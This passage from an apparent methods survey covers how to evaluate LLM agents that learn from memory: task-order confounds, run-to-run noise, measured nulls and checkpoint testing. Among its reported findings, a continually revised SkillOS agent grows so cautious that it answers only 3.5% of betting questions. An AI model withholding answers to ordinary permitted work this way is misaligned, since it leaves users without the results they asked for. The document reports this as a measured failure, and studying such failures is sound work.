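A change in the task mix can't explain the fall, because every run covers the same 812 tasks. Ye and colleagues think the default order acts as a curriculum that helps these methods. An agent that starts with easy tasks can collect sound lessons before it needs them. But shuffling also changes which kinds of task follow one another. Running the tasks from hard to easy, or shuffling only those of similar difficulty, would test the curriculum explanation more directly.

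The comparison also lacks a control, because Ye and colleagues report the no-memory agent's score only for the default task order. They do so because they treat its tasks as independent, which is reasonable if every website returns to its original state before each task. If changes to a site persist, an agent that closes a GitLab issue in one task can alter the correct answer to another, and shuffling could lower the score of even an agent with no memory.

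Some of the results are consistent with such a cause. The two methods store very different things, yet in the shuffled orders both scored 42–44% on shopping, 45–47% on GitLab and 55–57% on shop administration, all below the no-memory agent. However, ReasoningBank recovered part of its loss when it had better information for writing memories, so its memory was probably responsible for at least some of that loss. Running the no-memory agent in each shuffled order would be a cheap way to check, since one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25.

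Other base models showed the same pattern, though less strongly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score from 49.0% to 51.0% in the default order, but the score was 48.0% in the first shuffle. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBank, had reported a 7.2-point gain with the same model, though on fewer tasks and with a different harness. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 40.6% without memory, 40.5% with ReasoningBank in the default order and 37.0% with it in the first shuffle.

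Memory also made the results less repeatable. Ye and colleagues compared the spread across three runs with and without memory in 24 cases (two methods on 12 groups of tasks). The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11. With ReasoningBank, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 on the GitLab tasks and from 2.8 to 8.3 on the map tasks.

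Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The largest increase, sevenfold, was on a group of SCUBA tasks where the best and worst runs without memory differed by only one task, and that small gap may have been luck. The increase also depends on the model. Across the default order and one shuffle of WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore doubtful that memory increases the spread in general. But Gemini's best and worst runs with ReasoningBank differed by 9.4 points on GitLab, so a single run would have been unreliable.

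Ye and colleagues also tried a more flexible system, in which a separate agent reviews each attempt and edits files of instructions and skills. They ran it on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as scheduling and email. The system's memory lowered the overall success rate from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

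Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's memories to find out what went wrong. Many recommended actions that the agent could not take. The agent could only use a browser, but its memories often advised calling a site's API, an interface for other programs. The model that wrote the memories had no information about this restriction. Other memories recommended asking the user for confirmation, but the benchmark has no user, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until it ran out of time.

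Ambiguous tasks and grading errors produced other bad lessons. In one task, the user said they grind their teeth and asked for something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard on the shopping site, but it gave dental advice, failed, and stored a reminder to ask about symptoms before giving medical guidance. Another task was to find how much the user spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent correctly answered "$0.00", but the grader accepted only "0". The agent then stored advice to look for purchases made under other accounts.

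The map tasks show how one accident can affect an entire run. When the map website failed to load directions, as it sometimes did, the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and scaled it up to estimate the driving distance. The grader sometimes accepted the estimate, and the agent saved the method as a reliable fallback. It then retrieved this lesson in later map tasks and used the method again. The agent retrieved the lesson more often when it had saved it earlier in the run.

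This could explain some of the extra spread between runs. Two runs with the same tasks, order and settings can diverge because a web page loads in one and times out in the other. For the same reason, the effect of a change in the environment can outlast the change itself, since the agent may still avoid the directions page after the site works again.

Ye and colleagues tried three remedies that change only how the system writes memories. They supplied the grading rules after each task, reported which clicks and text entries had failed, and told the model not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. Together, these raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order, to 52.7%, and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores were below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory.

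They calculate that the changes closed 31% of the loss from shuffling. The published scores give 33% if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order, and about 44% if it is measured from the no-memory baseline. On either measure, more than half of the loss remains unexplained. Supplying the grading rules also gives the agent information it would rarely have in deployment.

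### Mixing different kinds of work

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience still helps an agent when a stream of tasks contains different kinds of work. It takes 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which cover work in everyday apps, tool calls, web research, expert academic questions, software repair and customer support. It arranges the same 300 tasks in three ways. In the *isolated* streams, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In the *sequential* stream, it works through one benchmark after another and keeps its memory throughout. In the *interleaved* stream, tasks from all six benchmarks arrive in random order.

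Because the tasks are the same, differences between the streams can't come from an easier or harder mix. Yan and colleagues also kept the order of tasks within each benchmark the same across the three arrangements. They tested five methods with three base models and three random task orders, which makes 45 comparisons with a memoryless agent for each arrangement. The agents received no verdicts from the graders, so they had to judge their own work.

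Experience raised the score in 34 of the 45 comparisons in the isolated streams and in 28 of 45 in each of the other two. The average gains were 1.37 points for isolated, 0.75 for sequential and 0.90 for interleaved streams. These averages are close together compared with their uncertainty (a spread of 0.80 points for the isolated streams), so they are weak evidence for ranking the arrangements. The differences between methods are more informative:

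| Method | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness editing | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

ACE puts its playbook into the agent's prompt, so advice about repairing software is also present when the agent answers a customer. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill retrieve only the stored items that seem relevant, which may protect them from such interference. All three did best in the interleaved stream. With Claude Opus 4.7, ACE's average fell from 67.0% in the isolated streams to 61.9% in the interleaved one. Interference is a plausible explanation, but about 70% of that fall came from the 50 customer-support tasks.

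ReasoningBank's good result in the interleaved stream does not contradict its losses on shuffled WebArena tasks, because the two experiments shuffle different things. Yan and colleagues randomise the tasks within each benchmark in all three arrangements, so even their isolated streams have no easy-to-hard order. Their experiment tests whether different kinds of work interfere with each other, and it provides little evidence about whether ReasoningBank needs to start with easy tasks.

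The size of the gains is less certain than the contrast between streams. For each model, every method and arrangement is compared with the same memoryless baseline. Nearly all the baseline scores are multiples of two points, which is what one attempt at each of 50 tasks would produce. If Opus 4.7 had solved three more customer-support tasks without memory, its baseline average would be one point higher, and most of its average gain of 1.23 points would disappear. An error in this baseline would not affect comparisons between arrangements, because it would shift all their gains equally.

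Yan and colleagues also conclude that a model must be capable enough to benefit from experience, because GPT-5.4 had the lowest baseline and its score fell on average. Of the two models that did benefit, Opus 4.7 had the higher baseline but gained less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 2.37 points on average. GPT-5.4's low baseline may be misleading, though. Without memory, it answered only one of the 50 academic questions correctly, compared with 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 for Opus 4.7. A gap this large suggests a problem with the setup, such as the answer format. Without those questions, GPT-5.4's baseline would be 3 points below Gemini's instead of 11, so there is little evidence that it is a much weaker model.

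The sequential stream always presents the six benchmarks in the same order, with customer support last, so the effect of a benchmark's position can't be separated from the effect of its content. Repeating the test with the benchmarks in other orders would separate the two effects.

### Frozen harnesses on a changing stream

Liu and colleagues asked whether an agent needs to keep learning once it has learned something useful. Their systems revise the agent's harness (its instructions, skills and tools) after every batch of tasks. To test the value of later revisions, they froze copies of the harness at several points and compared each copy with the continually revised version on the same later batches.

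They also measured how far the later tasks had moved from those the frozen harness had learned from. The measure compares properties that the agent can see, such as a betting question's topic, price and trading volume. For two groups of tasks *A* and *B*, it is

*E*(*A*, *B*) = 2*d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*A*, *A*) − *d*(*B*, *B*)

where *d* is the average difference between pairs of tasks. If tasks differ by 0.30 on average between the groups and by 0.25 within each group, the shift is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Subtracting the differences within groups matters because a varied stream is not necessarily a changing one. Two groups can each contain very different tasks and still have the same mix.

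On average, frozen harnesses scored 5.6 points below those that kept changing, and they fell further behind as the tasks shifted (*r* = −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect downward relation). The average combines rather different results:

| Stream | System | Comparisons | Frozen minus updated (points) | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting questions | Multi-agent | 41 | −7.0 | −0.86 |
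| Betting questions | A-Evolve | 22 | +0.8 | −0.64 |
| Security challenges | Multi-agent | 7 | −12.1 | +0.33 |
| Security challenges | A-Evolve | 4 | −15.0 | −0.95 |

Most of the evidence comes from one stream, since 63 of the 74 comparisons use betting questions. The multi-agent system shows the opposite relation on the security challenges, but seven comparisons are too few to conclude much. Each system also has only one recorded learning history per stream, and a second run could develop differently.

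One of the A-Evolve comparisons could serve as a placebo. On the betting questions, A-Evolve made its last revision at cycle 20, and Liu and colleagues froze one of their copies at cycle 22. That copy should therefore be identical to the "updated" version, and any difference between them in those 11 comparisons should be noise. The published averages combine these comparisons with those for a copy frozen at cycle 7. Reporting them separately would show how much two runs of the same harness differ and whether noise alone can produce a trend.

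A harness frozen early has also had less experience, which puts it at a disadvantage whether or not the tasks shift. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing early and late copies of the multi-agent harness on the same batches. Compared with the later copy, the older copy's extra loss grew with its extra distance from the current tasks (*r* between 0.81 and 0.88), and adjusting for batch difficulty barely changed the result. This makes it more likely that shift has a real effect, though the check covers only ten batches for each pair.

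Continuing to revise the harness can also make an agent worse. In roughly the second quarter of the betting stream, Liu and colleagues' adaptation of SkillOS, a system that maintains a library of skills, scored 19.6 points above a static agent with the same base model. By the last stage, it was 20.7 points below the static agent, and its stored instructions had doubled in length. It had become so cautious that it answered only 3.5% of the questions, down from 47.2%, and the scoring counts unanswered questions as wrong. The static agent faced the same questions, so a harder final stage alone can't explain the reversal.

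### What each remedy misses

There are four common ways to keep changes in the tasks from looking like learning. Each leaves something out:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy on the same tasks | Changes in mix and difficulty | Differences in the environment if each agent changes its own |
| Several random orders | The advantage of one particular order | Real trends, and any benefit from a sensible order |
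| Fixed probe tasks | Changes in the tasks used for measurement | Skill at new kinds of task |
| Reweighting by task type | Changes in the mix of known types | Changes within a type |

The most direct remedy is to compare the agent with a frozen copy of itself. Comparing it with a copy that has no memory measures the value of all the agent's experience, while comparing it with a copy frozen after 100 tasks measures the value of what the agent learned later. The copy should run at the same time as the agent, so that any update to the base model affects both. If the baseline was recorded in January and the provider updates the model in March, the update will look like learning.

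Running the learning episodes in random orders shows whether a result depends on the sequence. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) gives three methods the same five learning episodes in three orders, with the same test episodes and random seeds. SkillOpt came first in the original order, SkillBoost in the reversed order and Consolidated Memory in the third. Three orders are enough to show that the ranking is unstable, but too few to establish which method is usually best.

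Shuffling also tests only the variety already in the benchmark. *EASE* (2026) uses six random orders of the same 120 household tasks, but cautions that real streams can mix domains and difficulty in ways that are hard to model. Shuffling is invalid for forecasting, because an agent could learn how an election ended before it predicts the campaign's last month.

Testing the agent on the same probe tasks at every checkpoint avoids these problems. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses streams that change in one respect at a time, such as topic, domain or workflow, and one stream that combines the changes. After every block of 50 tasks, it freezes the agent and tests it on held-out tasks from every part of the stream, including parts the agent has not reached. This measures both forgetting and transfer, but it requires a lot of testing. The combined stream has 200 learning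 tasks, and testing four checkpoints on 200 held-out tasks, with eight attempts per task, takes 6,400 attempts.

*SEA-Eval* (2026) instead puts its probes in the task stream, returning to a target task between unrelated ones. This uses fewer resources, but the agent can learn from every repeat. Fixed probes can also go out of date when a website changes.

Reweighting needs only a success rate for each task type and a fixed mix of types to apply to both periods, so it requires no further runs. In the opening example, with equal weights for easy and hard tasks, the agent that never learned scores 55% in both periods, and the one that improved rises from 55% to 65%. The method is unreliable for rare types. If a type has only ten tasks but receives half the weight, one lucky success raises the overall score by 5 points.

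The choice of weights can even reverse a conclusion. In EvoLink-Bench, Chen and colleagues report that one system's average score was 3.46 points higher with its learning procedure turned on than with it off. When they left out one domain, the average was 1.68 points lower with the procedure on. A user whose work includes little of that domain should expect a loss, so a breakdown by task type is more useful than any single average.

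### When adapting is the skill to measure

A test with no shifts would not measure whether an agent notices when websites, prices or company rules change, which users need it to do. In Continual Learning Bench, mixing the database questions from before and after the migration would test whether an agent can remember two databases rather than whether it can adapt to the change. Where they can, Asawa and colleagues shuffle only within each stage, which varies the order but preserves the shift.

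Recent results can also be more relevant than a long average. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that web text changes considerably over time, and that methods that account for each score's date predict a model's future performance better than averaging all its scores. Even using the latest score as the forecast was more accurate than using the average. The finding concerns ordinary language models rather than agents with memory, but the same reasoning applies to a company choosing an agent for next month's work.

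To measure adaptation, a tester can keep the real order and run three versions of the agent: one with no memory, one frozen just before the shift, and one that continues to learn. Suppose they produce these success rates (again invented):

| Version | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40% | 30% |
| Frozen before the shift | 60% | 45% |
| Still learning | 60% | 58% |

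The learning agent's own curve shows a small decline. But the memoryless version lost 10 points, so the new tasks are harder. The frozen version's advantage over it shrank from 20 points to 15, which suggests that some of the old knowledge no longer applies. On the new tasks, continued learning was worth 13 points, and the agent's total gain from experience rose from 20 to 28. (This reading assumes that the harder tasks would otherwise have cost each version about the same number of points.)

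Such a test still measures adaptation to only one shift, such as a database migration, even if it includes forty questions about it. An agent that copes well with renamed tables may keep applying an old refund policy for weeks, so a claim that it adapts in general requires tests on several different kinds of shift.

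## Telling a gain from noise

A gain can pass every control described so far and still be due to chance. Language models generate text partly at random and web pages time out, so an agent that scores 53% today may score 49% tomorrow with nothing changed.

Testing on more tasks, the usual remedy for noise, helps less than expected when an agent has persistent state, because all the tasks in a stream share the same notes. An agent that saves one bad lesson early may repeat the mistake for the rest of the stream, as Ye and colleagues saw on WebArena's map tasks, so its later failures can all come from that lesson. For judging whether an agent learns, one pass through 180 tasks is therefore closer to one observation than to 180. Separate runs are independent because each starts from an empty state.

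Very small differences can change the outcome of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In two runs on one task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a phrase. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. These agents had no memory between tasks, but in an agent that saves lessons, such a difference could affect every later task.

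### Comparing two runs of 180 tasks

Suppose first that the 180 tasks are independent and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each. The standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 180) = 3.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √(3.7² + 3.7²) = 5.3 points. The runs would have to differ by about 10 points (1.96 × 5.3) to pass the usual 5% significance test, so a 3-point gain from one run of each agent is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

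Comparing the runs task by task lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores, because tasks that both runs solve or both fail cancel out. If the runs disagree on a share *D* of the *N* tasks and their scores differ by *g*, the standard error is √((*D* − *g*²)/*N*). With 20% disagreement and a 3-point gain, the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 5.3.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a similar case in which two models score near 50% on a coding benchmark of 164 problems. The smallest difference that can be detected is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison and about 8 with a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

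Notes shared between tasks raise the standard error again because they correlate the results within a run. If the results of *N* tasks have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the run's score is multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. With 180 tasks, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies it by 2.79. The unpaired standard error then rises from 5.3 points to 8.8 if both runs keep persistent state, or to 7.3 if one of them is a stateless baseline. A longer stream doesn't remove this extra error unless the correlation fades between distant tasks. At a constant 0.01, the scores of separate 10,000-task runs would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

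Repeated runs on one stream of tasks support a claim about that stream, but a claim about new work must also allow for the choice of tasks. Wang separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one agent always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 and another always solves the same 52. The second agent will lead by 2 points in every run, yet another 100 tasks could easily reverse that lead.

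### How many runs a 3-point gain needs

The number of runs depends on the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the scores when the same agent repeats the same stream. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

runs of each agent, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same formula for equal spreads. For a 3-point gain it yields:

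| Spread of each agent | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 4 |
| 2.5 points | 11 |
| 4 points | 28 |
| 5 points | 44 |

Their coding agents had spreads of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Those figures come from 500 tasks. If the noise per task were the same, a stream of 180 tasks would have a spread of about 1.5 × √(500/180) = 2.5 points, which puts it in the second row even before counting any variation from memory.

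The formula treats the spread as known. A tester who estimates it from the same few runs needs somewhat more runs, closer to six than four in the first row. Three pilot runs are little help in planning a study, because the true spread could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. With ten runs, the range is roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which has three runs of one agent, sensibly presents its standard deviations as descriptive statistics rather than confidence intervals.

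Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token) to zero did not reduce the spread in the coding tests, and one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one harness.

An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one unchanged coding agent whose overall score had a spread of only 0.94 points out of 100. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time. It passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. Comparing two of those runs case by case could have made it look as if the agent had learned some tasks and forgotten others.

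### Apparent learning in a model that never trained

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much learning a test of this kind shows when none has happened. The study covers training a model's weights on mathematics problems, but its *measured null* is also useful for agents that act in an environment and keep notes. The measured null is the apparent improvement found when an unchanged system goes through the same measurement as the one that is supposed to have improved.

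They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for three rounds. In STaR, the model trains only on its own solutions that reach the correct answer. In majority-vote self-training, it answers each problem eight times and trains on a solution that agrees with its most common answer, so it needs no answer key. For comparison, they also used distillation, training it on correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b.

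Their *ledger* tracks every test problem from the first evaluation to the last. A problem that goes from unsolved to solved is *learned*, and one that goes from solved to unsolved is *corrupted*. Other categories cover problems that never change or that change and change back. The *corruption-to-learning ratio* is the number corrupted divided by the number learned, so a ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

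Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model the same 200 problems twice, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. On the second run, it solved 6 problems it had failed the first time and failed 9 it had solved, a ratio of 1.5 losses per gain. If the model had been trained between the two runs, those figures would have looked like evidence that the training did more harm than good.

Much of this comes from batching. A server processes many requests together, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how they are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two passes, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. The remaining changes may come from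 other customers' requests on the same server, which a tester can't control.

The remedy was to sample 128 answers per problem and use the solve rate to classify it. A problem becomes solved when its rate reaches 0.59 and unsolved when it drops below 0.41. Between those thresholds, it keeps its previous status. On the same 200 problems, the untrained model now had no learned problems and one corrupted problem. One problem that was listed as corrupted in the single-answer ledger had a solve rate of 0.898 both times.

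### Why a higher threshold failed

Researchers also want to know whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. One common measure, the *expansion rate*, starts with the problems that the original model failed on every attempt and gives the share that the trained model solves at least once.

The untrained model failed 25 of 60 AIME competition problems on all 128 attempts. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the same model again, it solved 7 of those 25, an expansion rate of 0.280 without any training. The self-trained models in their main comparison scored between 0.167 and 0.364.

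Each of the seven was a single success in 128 attempts, so requiring two successes lowered the untrained model's rate to zero in that comparison. Xu and colleagues could test the rule on more comparisons without running new evaluations, because every training experiment had begun with its own evaluation of the untrained model. Those eleven evaluations gave 110 ordered pairs. Across all the pairs, the two-success rule still produced an average rate of 0.058, slightly above the 0.048 measured for one self-trained model.

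If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 37% chance of succeeding at least twice in the next 128. So about one such problem in ten would count as newly solved even under the stricter rule of two successes. Requiring five successes brought the false rate down to 0.003, but the right threshold depends on the benchmark and the number of attempts, and a high threshold also misses small real improvements.

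Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared each trained model's 128 attempts with that pool using Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability that chance alone would put so many of the successes on the trained model's side. For a problem with no successes in 1,408 attempts before training and two in 128 afterwards, it is

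(128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535) = 0.007

With only one success afterwards, the probability would be 128/1,536 = 0.083, so one lucky answer is no longer enough. Because 60 tests will produce some small probabilities by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of detections that are false to 5%.

They then checked the test itself by treating each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn as the "trained" one. The test raised no false alarms, but they note that this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 24%.

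### The rest of the seven failures

*Phantom Gains* lists seven mistakes, each of which led to a false conclusion in the study's own data:

| Mistake | False conclusion | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model loses more than it learns | Testing the untrained model twice |
| Counting one success as expansion | Self-training brings new problems within reach | The untrained model's own expansion rate |
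| A fixed limit on answer length | Distillation does the most damage | Logging how many answers hit the limit |
| Too few problems | Two training methods do equal damage | Calculating the sample size in advance |
| One training run per method | Majority-vote training does less damage than STaR | Three runs of each |
| Too few safety prompts | Self-training makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests | More prompts and repeated tests |
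| Measuring the null once | Requiring two successes removes every false expansion | All 110 untrained comparisons |

The length limit matters for agents too, since most of them work under a cap on steps or tokens. The distilled model picked up its teacher's wordy style, and after one round the share of its answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The grader marked these as wrong, which made distillation look like the most destructive method. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. This probably overstates the improvement, because answers to easy problems are more likely to finish, but the limit clearly caused much of the apparent damage.

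Only problems near the borderline tend to change status, so counting changes takes far more problems than comparing averages. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes per method, but the comparison needed about 249.

Repeating the training mattered just as much. On the same 175 problems, majority-vote training had corruption-to-learning ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 in three runs. The first run alone would have suggested more learning than corruption, the opposite of the other two. STaR's ratios stayed between 0.45 and 0.74.

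The first safety test used ten prompts, and the refusal rate fell by 10 points. With 50 prompts, three tests of the same majority-vote model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant by itself, and a team that had tested only once might have published it.

### What held up

Some effects remained after all these checks. The untrained model solved 22 of the AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation significantly improved 8 to 11 of them in each of its three runs, while the self-training methods improved 0 to 2. This is good evidence that the stronger teacher helped with problems the model rarely solved. The evidence is weaker for problems entirely out of the model's reach, because on the ten that the untrained model never solved, distillation improved two to four in each run and the self-training methods none or one,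 and this difference was not statistically significant.

The losses were also more than noise. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, STaR corrupted 106 and learned 149, while average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Untrained models given the same number of evaluations typically corrupted 8 and learned 10. The average alone would have hidden STaR's losses, though a more ordinary set of problems would contain fewer borderline ones to lose.

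These results come from one small model, three short rounds of training and one subject, so they don't show that self-training can never extend what a model can do.

### The same check for an agent

For an agent with persistent state, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Decide before any run which figure to report, such as the gain, the rise from early to late tasks, or the number of newly solved tasks.
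2. Send an unchanged agent through the whole stream several times. This is usually the stateless baseline. For a claim about learning after task 100, it is a copy frozen at task 100.
3. Compute the chosen figure from the unchanged runs as if the agent had learned. For a gain, this means subtracting one unchanged run from another, for every pair. The results are the measured null.
4. Run the learning agent several times from an empty state, over the same days as the unchanged one.
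5. Report the average gain next to the null, with an interval that includes the spread of both agents.

Take a stream of 200 tasks and six runs of each agent (invented scores, in percent):

| Agent | Six runs | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| Learning | 47, 50, 53, 55, 58, 58 | 53.5 | 4.4 |

Two runs of the unchanged agent can differ by 5 points. A tester who runs each agent once could report anything from a 10-point gain to a 6-point loss. The average gain is 3 points, but the 95% interval, −1.7 to 7.7, includes zero, so six runs are not enough to tell the gain from noise.

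If the tester had measured only the unchanged agent and assumed that the learning agent varied as little, the interval would have been 0.6 to 5.4 and the gain would have looked reliable. Runs of the unchanged agent can't replace repeated learning runs, because it keeps no notes through which an early chance event could affect later tasks. In most of the cases that Ye and colleagues compared, web agents' results varied more with memory than without it.

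The two runs at 58% scored far above any run of the unchanged agent, so the notes written in those runs probably helped. It is unclear whether the agent will write equally good notes in the next run. The tester could freeze those two sets of notes and try them several times on held-out tasks, which would show whether the notes are useful but not how often the agent writes useful ones.

The number of unchanged runs needed depends on the figure. For the two-success expansion rate, Xu and colleagues recalculated the null from every subset of their eleven evaluations. It ranged from 0.022 to 0.098 with four evaluations, and stayed within 0.02 of the result from all eleven only when they used at least nine. An average score should settle sooner than a count of rare events, but three or four runs give only a weak estimate of any null.

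The cost is modest for cheap models. A pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost $25, so nine runs of an unchanged agent would cost $225. Tasks in a stateless run can also run in parallel if the environment resets between them. A study of several memory methods can pool their stateless baselines, as long as each method gets a fresh baseline run and the agents are identical once their memory is wiped. Repeating the baseline also captures variation that Continual Learning Bench's intervals leave out.

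Testing individual tasks is much less practical. Sampling 128 answers to a mathematics problem takes little compute, but doing the same for 180 agent tasks would require 23,040 attempts, and each attempt at a late task needs a copy of the notes as they stood when the agent reached that task. With five runs, the ledger's rule would count a task as newly solved only if all five succeeded. With ten runs of each agent, if only one task improved and it went from 0 successes to 8, the change would just miss significance after correcting for 180 tasks.

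The statistics may not transfer either. A simple binomial calculation came close to the measured null for the mathematics solve rates because separate answers to one problem are nearly independent, which is not true of attempts that share notes or a website that an earlier attempt has altered. A measured null also does not show why a score rose, because a gain from extra attempts or a leaked answer format will exceed it just as easily as a gain from real learning.

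### Reporting repeated runs

A single average also doesn't show how dependably an agent succeeds, which research on agent reliability measures in several ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Their *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that solved the task. It is 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails and 0 for one it solves half the time. Two agents can therefore both have 80% accuracy but differ in consistency, with a score of 1 for an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, and 0.36 for an agent that solves every task in 80% of runs.

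Consistency was low for all 15 models and improved little in newer ones. With five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, since a task with a true success rate of exactly 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

It is simpler to report how many tasks the agent solved at least once and how many it solved every time. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents averaged 34.4%, but over five attempts it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% all five times. For a learning agent, each attempt should come from a separate run, and the same figures should be reported for the unchanged agent. Otherwise readers can't tell whether experience made the agent more reliable or only made its results more varied.

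*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than from differences between repeated runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), where language models run businesses in a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in final wealth was between runs of the same model. The reported correlations are 0.893 for an average of five runs and 0.944 for ten, which imply about 0.63 for a single run. A high correlation can mislead, because adding one very weak model to the comparison raises it without making two similar agents easier to tell apart. A learning agent and its baseline are usually similar.

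Grading by a language model needs repeating too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a spread of 0.70 points across three complete runs of a Kimi 2.6 agent. Grading one fixed set of Kimi 2.6 transcripts three times gave a spread of 0.79 points. Complete runs should vary at least as much as regrading alone, so either the agent's settings differed or three repetitions were too few to measure either spread. Either way, the grader's inconsistency was about as large as the total variation between runs, and a tester who repeats only the agent can't tell how much of that variation comes from the grader.

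A usable report would give the score of every run with and without persistent state, the number of runs that crashed or hit a limit, and the results for each task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends reporting recurring failures and how complete each run's record is, with each measure kept separate rather than merged into one score. It recommends that testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. The number of runs should also be fixed in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the gain looks significant will eventually find one by chance. Choosing the best of many versions after seeing their scores has a similar effect, and rerunning the winner on only the original test tasks doesn't fully correct it.

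## Following an agent over a long run

A gain that holds up across repeated runs may still apply only to the point where those runs stopped. An agent can improve for 100 tasks and then lose its gains as its notes grow, or get better at one kind of work while getting worse at another. A final score doesn't show either change, and the agent's scores during the stream don't show them reliably because each one comes from a different task.

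### Testing frozen copies

The remedy is to copy the agent's persistent state at several points, called checkpoints, and test every copy on the same held-out tasks:

1. Before the run, set aside held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds that arrive late.
2. At each checkpoint, copy everything the agent carries forward, such as notes, skills, databases and edited code. Make the first copy before task 1.
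3. Give each held-out task its own duplicate of that copy, and delete the duplicate afterwards.
4. Run the same held-out tasks with the state switched off.
5. Keep the results away from the agent and from any procedure that chooses its updates.

Step 3 prevents the agent from learning from the test. Making the files read-only would also work, but it can break an agent that needs to write notes during a task. Step 4 shows whether the base model or the environment changed between checkpoints.

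Suppose a customer-service agent works through a stream of refund and delivery tasks, and its stateless baseline solves 50% of each kind (invented numbers). Its frozen copies score as follows:

| Checkpoint | Refunds | Deliveries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 50 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| After task 100 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| After task 150 | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| After task 200 | 90% | 20% | 55% |

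The average shows a small, steady gain of 5 points, but the agent's success rate on delivery tasks falls by 30 points to 20%, less than half of what it would be with no notes. A company whose work is 80% deliveries would see a score of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. With 50 held-out tasks of each kind, the standard error of the 30-point fall is about 9 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

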